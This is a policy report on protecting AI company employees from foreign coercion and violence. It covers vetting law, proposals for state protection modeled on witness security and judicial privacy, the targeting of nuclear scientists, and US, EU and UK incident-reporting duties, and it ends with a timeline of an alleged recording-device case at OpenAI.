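A private company that banned foreign staff on its own initiative would take a considerable legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that the ban does not by itself cover citizenship, so a rule against all noncitizens is harder to challenge under Title VII than one against people from China. But the Immigration and Nationality Act protects refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders from discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. Many courts also read Section 1981, an older civil rights statute, as protecting noncitizens more generally.

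Complying with export rules does not excuse all discrimination against noncitizens. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated against noncitizens while trying to comply with those rules. The department said a company can check whether someone needs an export license without restricting jobs to citizens.

A company has more legal room to restrict who it hires if the government imposes the requirement. Title VII has an exception for jobs with national-security requirements under a federal statute or executive order, and immigration law has one for citizenship rules that a law, regulation or government contract requires. A formal federal program would therefore protect employers better than informal pressure to avoid hiring foreigners, but it would give employees less protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme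 Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside bodies generally can't review the reasons for denying one.

In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character and background must get the applicant's consent, and the applicant can ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organization works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests letting the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, or having Congress override these state rules for a defined set of AI jobs.

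Either change would protect intelligence sources, but it would leave the employee unable to correct a mistake. She might lose a job because an agency confused her with someone of the same name. If the government advises companies on vetting, it should at least let her give her side to a reviewer who can see the evidence.

### Suspicion and silence

A company most needs to hear from employees whom a foreign government can threaten, but badly designed vetting can discourage them from reporting threats. Suppose a Chinese engineer learns that security officers in her hometown have visited her parents and asked about her work. If her company takes sensitive projects away from anyone with "foreign influence" problems, reporting the visit could end her career there. If she is on a work visa, losing the job could also force her to leave the country.

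A foreign-born engineer may trust the government even less than she trusts her employer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* reports that Anthropic has told investors its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel." The company did not claim that this had happened. If she believes it might, she will hesitate to tell the FBI about a threat, particularly if the company has already had to lock her out of a model because of her citizenship.

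No study has measured whether vetting changes how often AI staff report threats. The argument that it discourages reporting rests on ordinary incentives and on the fear that Xie and colleagues found among academics. Vetting could also encourage reporting, because an employee who has already discussed her family with a security officer has less to hide and knows whom to call. SEAD-4 encourages prompt reporting of foreign threats by counting it in a person's favor, and a company can do the same.

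For most AI staff, the evidence favors checks based on a person's access and contacts over a ban based on nationality. The security case for restrictions is strongest for the small group who can copy or alter a frontier model. A company may reasonably decline to give someone such a role because a hostile government could threaten her family. It should decide this before she takes the job, explain the decision, and offer her equally good work elsewhere in the company. If she is threatened after she has started, the company can pause her riskiest access but keep her pay and seniority the same, so that she doesn't lose her career by reporting the threat.

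## Protection by the state

A company can keep a threatened engineer on full pay and hire guards for her, but it can't arrest the person threatening her or find out what a foreign intelligence service is planning. Governments can do both, though they usually reserve personal protection for officials, judges and witnesses.

Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, argued that the United States should consider protecting its leading AI experts too. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, was writing weeks after Israel killed a group of Iranian nuclear scientists. He reasoned that AI experts are also few in number and valuable to armed forces, so a rival state might attack them to slow American AI. Laws and physical security already protect the computing power, data, algorithms and energy that AI depends on, he wrote, but talent is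 "dangerously exposed." He suggested three ways to protect it:

- **Voluntary protection modeled on witness security.** The government could help an expert move to a city with a stronger police presence. Frazier doubts that many would agree to change their names.
- **Subsidies** for AI companies that improve their own protection of employees.
- **Information-sharing** between AI companies and the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Experts could tell a trusted group of officials about planned trips abroad, worrying emails and suspicious activity.

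### What happened to nuclear scientists

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have gathered data on nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" from 1944 through 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. They count cases in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. Frazier cites their work but gives the figure as more than 100 scientists.

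The total is therefore not a count of assassinations. Targeting began in World War II, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, partly to obtain the scientists' expertise. NDISC's *Targeting the Talent* summarizes an earlier talk in which Whitlark counted 48 killings.

In Jordan and Whitlark's data, at least four states targeted scientists in the nuclear programs of nine countries. Israel and the United States have allegedly done so most often, and since 1950 the victims have usually worked for Egypt, Iran or Iraq.

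The numbers are uncertain even for the best-known cases. Jordan and Whitlark count ten scientists from Iran's nuclear program killed between 2007 and the June 2025 war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six before the war. Tobey (2012) warned that press reports of such killings were murky and in some instances probably wrong. The institute identified 19 people who died in the war, but they include one scientist's wife and an AI expert who may have died only because a neighboring building exploded.

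Jordan and Whitlark argue that killing experts may delay a nuclear program but probably won't end it, because thousands of others may work on it. The deaths can also turn scientists into martyrs and make a government want the weapon more. The Institute for Science and International Security expects Iran to find it much harder to recover from the 2025 killings than from earlier ones, because Israel killed many of the most experienced people at once, threatened others through social media, and destroyed records that might have helped to train successors.

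Israel bombed nuclear facilities in the same campaign, so nobody can separate the effect of the deaths from that of the bombing. Frazier's argument doesn't depend on whether the tactic works, because a government that believes it works may use it even if the evidence is poor.

### How far the comparison fits AI staff

Most AI staff work for private companies, and most of what they build has civilian uses. They also far outnumber senior weapons scientists and share more of their knowledge. OpenAI still builds some of the world's most capable models, although Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Andrej Karpathy, all on Frazier's list of leading experts, have left. This suggests a rival couldn't stop a frontier company by killing a few famous people.

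Frazier cites the employees who demanded Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board fired him, and Altman's claim that Meta offered OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Both are evidence that colleagues and companies value these people highly. But a company may pay that much for a lead of a few months, and a state would want much more than that from an assassination.

The comparison is stronger in three ways. First, Israel's intelligence service allegedly bombed the home and firm of a private Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, in 1980 to warn Europeans against helping Iraq's nuclear program. Second, when companies share secrets with fewer people, as security specialists recommend, each of those people becomes harder to replace. Third, an attack could do more damage through fear than through lost expertise. Frazier imagines someone attacking a few experts at a Bay Area party and others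 then leaving the field or the country. This seems plausible because AI engineers can resign more easily than Iranian weapons scientists.

No state is publicly known to have tried to kill an AI researcher to slow AI development. Frazier thinks adversaries probably keep detailed lists of leading experts, but he infers this from how states have treated nuclear scientists.

Cryptocurrency executives are a closer comparison for criminal threats, because they also work for private companies and control valuable digital property. In January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency company Ledger, and his partner from their home. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom before police freed the couple. That May, masked men in Paris tried to drag the daughter of another cryptocurrency executive, Pierre Noizat, into a van in daylight.

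Kidnappers can often turn such a victim's password into money within minutes. Model weights are harder to steal and sell, particularly if no employee can export them alone. AI staff are therefore less attractive targets for an ordinary gang, unless it assumes that AI engineers are rich or is working for someone who wants the weights.

### Whether AI staff would count as civilians in war

In spring 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to attack American technology companies, which it accused of helping to find people for assassination. It called them "legitimate targets," according to Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026). The threat covered 17 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the Guard told their employees in the region to leave their workplaces.

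Quartz reported that the Guard appeared to be aiming at company infrastructure in the Middle East. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts* argues that a threat to this infrastructure is, realistically, also a threat to the people who work there. Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1. In November, Iran's top security official threatened AI facilities under construction in the region if the war resumes, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). These threats are a reason to protect staff in the Gulf, but they aren't evidence that Iran is targeting particular researchers.

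The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take "a direct part in hostilities." The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a test for this in 2009, which is influential but not binding. Under the test, a civilian loses protection only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Her act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and property that the law protects.
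2. The act causes that harm directly, not through a long chain of other people's decisions.
3. She does it to support one side against the other.

Weapons research usually fails the second condition, because other people must build, deploy and fire the weapon. But some experts the Red Cross consulted doubted that this should protect someone whose knowledge could decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons expert in World War II.

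The same disagreement arose over Israel's attacks in 2025. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, treats Iranian weapons scientists as direct participants because they were using exceptional expertise to prepare nuclear weapons for use against Israel. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt discusses the question only in the abstract because he hadn't seen the intelligence Israel relied on. Frazier finds support for both sides in US military documents. In his reading, the Defense Department's law-of-war manual treats scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants, but a 1989 memo by the military lawyer Hays Parks treats killing key weapons scientists as forbidden assassination.

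For AI staff, the answer would probably depend on the task. A researcher who improves a general chatbot is many steps away from any attack. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model during a military operation is much closer, and someone who maintains models on a classified network falls in between. Lawfare, a legal publication, advises technology companies to limit the risk that an enemy could treat employees as lawful targets. They could do this by leaving operational decisions to military personnel.

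A civilian may also die in a lawful attack on the place where she works. If an armed force uses a data center, an enemy may be allowed to bomb it after weighing the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage.

Frazier thinks clearer rules might make states less likely to attack AI experts. The rules would deter only states that care about the law. They would also make little difference to an engineer in San Francisco during peacetime, because killing her would already be murder, whatever she was working on.

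### Programs that already exist

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers free help to people who are likely to be targets. NCSC's *Cyber security high risk individuals* lists people who work in politics, academia, journalism and law. A university AI researcher seems to fit this description, but an engineer at an AI company might not.

One service from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blocks malicious sites on personal devices. When someone clicks on a link, their phone looks up the site's numerical address in an online directory, and the service withholds the address if the site is known to be malicious. UK Defence Journal's *NCSC ramps up support for those at risk during election* (2024) reported that the NCSC would offer the service to thousands of people. When it launched before the 2024 election, it was unclear how long it would last. A second service warns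 people who sign up if the NCSC detects malicious activity on their personal accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Expands Election Cybersecurity to Safeguard Candidates and Officials*.

Such blocking would help against known phishing sites but not new ones. It also wouldn't stop device-code phishing, which uses Microsoft's real website. The UK publishes separate guidance on physical threats and coercion, NPSA's *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals* (2024), which also covers protecting relatives.

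The United States gives federal judges a legal right to hide their addresses. In 2020, a lawyer dressed as a delivery driver went to Judge Esther Salas's home in New Jersey, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. Congress responded in 2022 with the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act. It bars data brokers from knowingly selling the personal details of judges and their close family, and requires websites to remove those details within 72 hours of a written request, with exceptions such as news reporting. General privacy law gives an engineer fewer rights to have a broker delete her address, and in many states she has no such right.

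In May 2025, after attacks on people in the cryptocurrency industry, France's interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, met industry leaders and promised them priority access to the police emergency line, security checks at their homes and briefings from elite police units. More kidnappings followed that year, but no one knows how many the measures prevented.

In the US witness security program, the Marshals Service moves witnesses and their dependents to a new place, usually under new names, and supports them until they can support themselves. In return, witnesses may have to leave their careers and lose contact with friends.

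China restricts foreign travel by some AI staff. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials were choosing people based on their importance to the country as well as their seniority and employer. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

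Both reports come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources. China's industry ministry didn't respond to requests for comment. Separately, China introduced public rules on September 15 that allow exit bans on people who officials believe endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

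| Program | Who qualifies | What they get | What triggers it | Who pays | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber services | People at high risk in politics, academia, journalism and law | Blocking of known malicious sites; alerts about personal accounts | Signing up | Government | Possibly some data about the sites they visit |
| US judicial privacy law | Federal judges and close family | Removal of addresses and other personal details | A written request | Mostly data brokers and websites | Almost nothing |
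| French police measures | People in the cryptocurrency industry | Priority emergency line, home checks, briefings | Kidnappings in the industry | Mostly government | Some privacy at home |
| US witness security | Endangered witnesses and their dependents | Relocation, usually a new identity, living expenses | A serious threat linked to testimony | Government | Their names, homes and many relationships |
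| China's travel limits | AI staff whom officials consider strategically important; some relatives | No reported personal protection | An official's judgment of their importance | Staff and employers bear the cost | Freedom to travel abroad without approval |

### A light, a middle and a heavy regime for AI staff

**A light regime** would combine the British services with an address-removal law like the one for judges. Any AI company employee could join without showing that someone had threatened her. Former employees could join too, because they still know valuable secrets but have lost their employer's protection. The government would also warn people when it learned that a foreign intelligence service was interested in them.

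US intelligence agencies already have a narrower duty. Under a 2015 directive, an agency that learns of a specific, credible plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim, with exceptions such as protecting its sources. The directive doesn't cover blackmail or seduction, so it didn't entitle Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a briefing about Alice Huang. He says he never received one. Agencies could choose to use the partnerships that NSPM-11 called for in June 2026 to give broader warnings.

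**A middle regime** would begin when police or the FBI judged that a particular person was in danger. She would get a home security check like those in France, a named officer to call, and a temporary move or guard if necessary. The officer would know that her employer is a likely espionage target, which a local patrol officer might not. After a set period, someone would review whether she still needed help.

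A large AI company could pay for the hotel and the guard, while the government paid for the police. Frazier's subsidies could help with the company's share, but they would do the most good at startups, universities and nonprofits, because a company that already spends millions on its chief executive's security doesn't need public money to protect its engineers.

**A heavy regime** would mean round-the-clock guards or permanent relocation, and should be limited to people whom a foreign state or an organized group is actively trying to kill. Relocation protects a witness largely because nobody in the new place knows who she is, but an AI researcher who keeps her name, publishes papers and speaks at conferences would be easy to find. Frazier notes that moving experts to the same city would cut costs but make them easier to identify, and many already live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Israel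 killed two of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in the same apartment building.

Even the heaviest protection may fail against a capable state. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's nuclear weapons program, was traveling with bodyguards when a remotely operated machine gun killed him in 2020. The danger can last for many years. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bombing in 2010 and was later one of the two scientists killed in that apartment building.

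### What $80,000 a year would buy

Frazier estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person each year, adjusted for inflation. He doesn't explain what the figure covers, and he accepts that protecting people who refuse to become anonymous would cost more.

Protecting AI company staff would probably cost several times more than Frazier's figure. Even at the $22 an hour that some guards at AI offices earn, one guard around the clock would cost about $193,000 a year in wages alone. Witness security is cheaper because relocation replaces most of the guarding, and the marshals provide 24-hour protection mainly when a witness is in a dangerous setting such as a trial. Anthropic spent $2.75 million on Dario Amodei's security in 2025, about 34 times Frazier's figure.

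Suppose six companies each nominated 100 key personnel. Frazier's figure would put the annual cost at $48 million, but wages for one guard each around the clock would come to about $116 million. Guarding all 600 would also be wasteful, because most will probably never face a serious threat. The government could offer them all the light regime for much less and reserve guards for the few in immediate danger.

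Frazier argues that the benefits would probably exceed the cost, because some of these experts are worth more than $100 million to their employers. But the benefit of protection is limited to the harm it prevents. If guards reduced an expert's yearly risk of being killed from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, a potential loss of $100 million to her employer would justify spending only $5,000 a year on guards. These odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of her life to herself and her family, but it shows why an assessment of the actual threat should come before expensive protection.

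### Who would be left out

The six people Frazier names as examples are all famous, and most have founded or run companies. He says his list is incomplete and recognizes that less famous experts and those at poorer startups may have no private security. A program that began with the best-known names would mostly help people who can already pay for guards.

It would also be unfair to the people who take similar risks for less money and recognition. Choosing people by their access or by the threats they receive would include the engineer who maintains the storage for the weights and a receptionist followed home by an angry stranger. Citizenship would be a poor condition for joining, because foreign-born staff may have relatives whom another government can threaten.

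A fair program would need a longer list of names, and that list would be worth stealing, just like a company's own list of key personnel. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The light regime could avoid much of this risk by letting people join without stating their employer or what they can access.

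### When protection becomes control

Frazier himself warns that an expert's own government may be a greater danger than its enemies. His example is Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist. Soviet officials were keeping a file on him by 1929 and arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

Even the light regime could reveal private information. Whoever runs a directory that blocks malicious sites can in principle see which sites a person's phone tries to reach, such as a medical clinic's site or another employer's job page. Frazier's information-sharing plan would collect more, because experts would also report their foreign travel. According to The Straits Times, some Chinese AI engineers had to report their trips before the government began to require approval for them. The United States has much stronger legal protections for freedom of movement, but officials could also use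 a list made to protect travelers to identify whom to stop from traveling.

Officials who think of experts as national assets may be tempted to monitor them and restrict their movements. To show how much a few people can matter, Frazier notes that the United States could have delayed the Chinese company DeepSeek by monitoring about 50 researchers with US academic ties and impeding their return to China. He doesn't endorse the idea. The US government did something similar in the 1950s to Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communism. It restricted his movements for five years, then let him leave for China, where he helped found the country's missile program.

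China's travel limits may give foreign recruiters fewer chances to approach its engineers abroad. But requiring approval for a family's travel also helps the state keep an engineer's spouse and children within reach, and a protection program should reduce that kind of leverage. The Business Times notes that the rules may push ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

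Frazier wants any American program to be voluntary and accountable, and suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. President Trump removed three of the board's members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum, so it may be a weak safeguard. Congress could write firmer limits into the program itself. The law could require protection officers to use what they learn only to keep participants safe, and bar them from passing it to immigration officials or to anyone deciding on a participant's security clearance. Participants should also be able to leave at any time and have their files deleted, without their employers learning that they had joined.

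## Existing reporting channels and legal duties

Police and intelligence agencies can't help a threatened engineer unless someone reports the threat, and few laws require anyone to report it. Most of AI companies' reporting duties begin after an attacker has broken into a system or a model has caused harm.

Suppose a blackmailer demands a password from the engineer who maintains the storage for her company's model weights, and she tells her employer before handing it over. Nobody has entered a system or copied a file yet. Two US reporting channels clearly cover her at this point: a voluntary report to the FBI and, if she has a security clearance, the rules for cleared contractors (private companies approved to handle classified information).

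| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Covers a threat before a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI report | Anyone, voluntarily | A suspected federal crime or threat | None | FBI | Not published, but details can emerge in court | Yes |
| US contractor rule, 32 CFR Part 117 | Cleared contractors and their cleared staff | Suspicious contacts; possible espionage or sabotage | Promptly for espionage; no fixed number of hours | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency; the FBI for possible espionage | Government security files | Yes, mainly for cleared staff |
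| CIRCIA, the US cyber-incident law | Many companies in critical infrastructure, once the final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident or a ransomware payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Exempt from public-records requests | No |
| US securities rules | Public companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company judges it material | Investors, through a public filing | None, though the attorney general can allow a delay | No |
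| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | Exempt from public-records requests | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours in an emergency | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | No |
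| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Two to 15 days under the code | European AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | No |
| UK reporting lines | Anyone, voluntarily | A suspicious approach, threat or cyberattack | None | Police, MI5 or the National Cyber Security Centre | Not published | Yes |

### Voluntary reports to the FBI

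Anyone can report a threat to the FBI by phone, through its website or at a field office. Employees don't need proof or their employer's permission. They can also report an approach that may not be a crime, such as a consultant's repeated questions about unpublished research. A report may be more useful to the FBI than to the company, because agents can compare it with reports from other companies and with intelligence that no company can see.

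Federal law doesn't generally require people or companies to report crimes. Someone who actively conceals a federal felony can be prosecuted, but silence alone usually isn't enough. A company that discovers a spy and quietly fires him may therefore have broken no law.

An employee may worry that explaining what the blackmailer wants will reveal trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her from liability under trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. It doesn't excuse anything she stole for the blackmailer before she came forward.

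The FBI can't promise secrecy. If prosecutors bring charges, some of the information reported to the FBI may appear in court papers, though federal law requires judges to protect trade secrets. Prosecutors can leave out the victim's name. They did so for the company in the Igor D'iu case, but reporters soon identified it as Palantir.

Reports can also leak. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* described suspected Chinese intrusions into government systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied responsibility. The article doesn't mention stolen company reports, but such intrusions are a reason to omit anything the FBI doesn't need, such as a full list of the people who can copy the weights.

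### What cleared contractors and their staff must report

The NISPOM rule for cleared contractors (32 CFR Part 117) is the closest thing in US law to a duty to report a threatened employee. It requires three kinds of report that could apply to the blackmailed engineer.

**Suspicious contacts.** The company must report any attempt by a person of any nationality to get unauthorized access to classified information or to compromise a cleared employee. It must also report contacts between its cleared employees and known or suspected foreign intelligence officers, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee. For most defense work, these reports go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

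The company must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office if it learns of actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at any of its locations.

The company must report **adverse information** about a cleared employee, meaning facts that cast doubt on whether the employee can still protect classified information. These facts can include serious debts or criminal conduct.

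Cleared employees also have a personal duty to report. *Security Executive Agent Directive 3*, which took effect in 2017, requires them to report attempts at elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement aimed at classified or other legally protected information. They must also report close and continuing relationships, including romantic ones, with foreign citizens, whether or not they suspect anything.

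Whether these rules cover the blackmailed engineer depends largely on whether she has a security clearance. If she does, the blackmailer's message is plainly an attempt to compromise a cleared employee. If she doesn't, the suspicious-contact rule may not apply, because the weights usually aren't classified. The duty to tell the FBI about possible espionage is broader, but her company may see only an anonymous blackmailer, with no sign of a foreign government behind him.

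An AI company may have a few dozen cleared staff who support military customers and thousands of uncleared staff who build the models. The contractor rules therefore give better protection to staff who handle government secrets than to staff who handle the company's own secrets.

The duty to report adverse information can also deter the people it is meant to help from coming forward. If a cleared engineer tells her employer that someone is blackmailing her over gambling debts, the employer must report both the blackmail and the debts, and the debts could lead to a review of her clearance. The clearance guidelines count prompt reporting in her favor but don't guarantee that she will keep her clearance.

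### Why contractors' reports fell while incidents rose

ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026) gives DCSA's latest annual count, for fiscal year 2025. Suspicious contact reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, while the incidents DCSA identified rose from just over 2,700 to about 2,900.

The numbers of reports and incidents can move in opposite directions because a contractor files a report after finding something suspicious, while DCSA counts an incident when it judges that a foreign entity was probably trying to obtain something sensitive. There was roughly one incident for every 12 reports in the first year and one for every eight in the second.

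One possible reason is that contractors sent fewer reports about harmless contacts. If a company stops forwarding every odd email and reports only the ones its security officer finds worrying, the total falls but the number of real attempts doesn't. Several reports can also describe one attempt. If a recruiter writes to 40 engineers at the same contractor, the company might send 40 reports one year but one combined report for a similar attempt the next.

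The most common method also changed. DCSA (2026) said in January that résumés ranked first in fiscal 2024, at 28% of reported attempts, followed by the exploitation of experts at 21%. In fiscal 2025, the exploitation of experts ranked first at 28%, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. If both figures are shares of identified incidents, attempts to exploit experts rose from about 570 to about 810. That is more than the rise in all incidents, so the total for other methods must have fallen slightly.

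This shift could help explain the fall in reports, since a foreign applicant can send the same résumé to hundreds of companies, while an invitation to consult usually goes to one chosen person. This is an inference, as neither ExecutiveGov nor Mondaq gives a reason for the fall.

DCSA's own work also affects the count, because the agency will find more incidents in the same reports if it studies them more carefully. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that DCSA carries out less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities and that its computer system lacks the analytic tools to easily identify risks and regional trends. DCSA may therefore miss some incidents in the reports it receives, and companies it rarely inspects may report less than they should.

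Both numbers leave out approaches that nobody noticed or reported, so they don't measure how often foreign services approach contractors' staff. They are better evidence of how the approaches happen. ExecutiveGov reports that foreign entities often asked experts for consultations or peer reviews, or invited them to conferences. Email was the most common method of contact, at 30%, and AI-enabled software was among the technologies the foreign entities sought. AI researchers routinely get requests and invitations like these, but most of their employers have no duty to report them, and nobody publishes a count.

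### Cyber-incident laws and the stock market

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which may not release them in response to public-records requests. Regulators generally can't use a report to punish the company that filed it.

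Nobody has to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for finalizing it and then aimed for May 2026, so a company's lawyers need to check its current status. The proposed rule would cover most large companies in the listed sectors, and probably the leading AI companies, especially those that sell software to the government.

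CIRCIA does not require a company to report that someone is blackmailing an engineer for access to its systems, even if the company knows who the blackmailer is and what he wants. The statute expressly excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" endangers information or computer systems. If the engineer gives the blackmailer her password and he uses it to copy the model weights, the company would probably then have 72 hours to report the theft.

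Defense contractors already have a similar duty to report, within 72 hours, cyber incidents that affect certain unclassified military information. It too is triggered by an incident on a computer system.

Since December 2023, securities rules have also required public companies to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule applies to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and would also apply to Anthropic if it went public, as it has prepared to do.

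The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event on or through the company's information systems. This would probably cover the theft of model weights, but not a researcher explaining a training method in person to someone posing as a friend, even if the method were worth more than the weights.

Public disclosure can also warn a spy that the company has found him. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety, and companies request a delay through the FBI. That gives a public company a reason to involve the FBI early, although the rule requires only a filing.

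### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. Its definition of an incident covers very little espionage, because unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

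If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt or another trigger applied. A threat against the engineer who guards the weights is even further from the definition of a reportable incident.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, mainly staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger to the public. This protection would often not cover an engineer who reports that someone is blackmailing her.

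New York's RAISE Act has "substantially identical text," according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline makes no difference to an employee whose situation isn't an incident under either law.

Both states also require developers to plan for the risks of using their own models internally and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Insiders who misuse or steal a model are one of those risks, so officials could learn from these reports how well a company protects its staff. But companies largely decide what to report, and the laws set no minimum standard for their plans.

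Delaney and colleagues suggest that the part of a company's report about insiders should cover how the company vets its staff, how many people have each level of access, how often employees break security rules and how the company defends them against social engineering. They recommend sending this part to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published version could show a malicious insider how to get around the defenses. The report would help officials spot a company with weak protections, but it might arrive months after somebody threatened an engineer.

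The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply and sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta has not, but it still has to comply with the act.

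The code comes closer to covering espionage than the American AI laws do. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and requires them to protect against insider threats. If the blackmailer got the weights, a signatory would have to tell the European AI Office even if nobody had been hurt. It wouldn't have to report his demand for the password, although the demand might show that its protection against insiders needed improvement.

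### The United Kingdom

The UK also relies on voluntary reports. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who thinks a foreign intelligence service has approached her can contact MI5, the domestic security agency, through its website. She can call the police about a threat of violence, and her company can report a cyberattack to the National Cyber Security Centre. No general law requires her or the company to report the approach.

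The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power or to help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in the UK. Each offense carries up to 14 years in prison. Police can investigate someone who tries to recruit an engineer at an AI company even if the secrets belong to a private company and the government has never classified them.

British reporting duties, like most American ones, apply when data or systems are damaged. A company that loses personal data generally has to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the government introduced a cybersecurity bill that set deadlines of 24 hours for a first notice of a serious incident and 72 hours for a full report. The bill covered essential services, large data centers and companies that manage other organizations'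 computer systems, but it did not create a duty to report threats against staff.

### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to a hidden recorder in 2026 is the best public example of an AI company reporting a suspected insider to the FBI. The suspect, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims about what he did before his arrest are allegations.

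- **Mid-August 2026.** About six weeks before he planted the device, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where important meetings took place, according to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*.
- **September 24–30.** Someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an encrypted recorder that could run continuously. Prosecutors have not charged her.
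- **About September 28.** Alfozan allegedly plugged the recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to use. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed him near the room that afternoon.
- **September 30.** OpenAI staff found the device, wrapped in toilet paper. The company contacted the FBI, but hasn't given the date.
- **October 5.** A newly installed camera filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recorder.
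- **October 9.** The FBI arrested him, and OpenAI dismissed him.
- **October 13.** A court unsealed the complaint. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting spoken communications, or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison.
- **October 19.** Judge Alex Tse refused to release him, citing a significant risk that he would not return to court.
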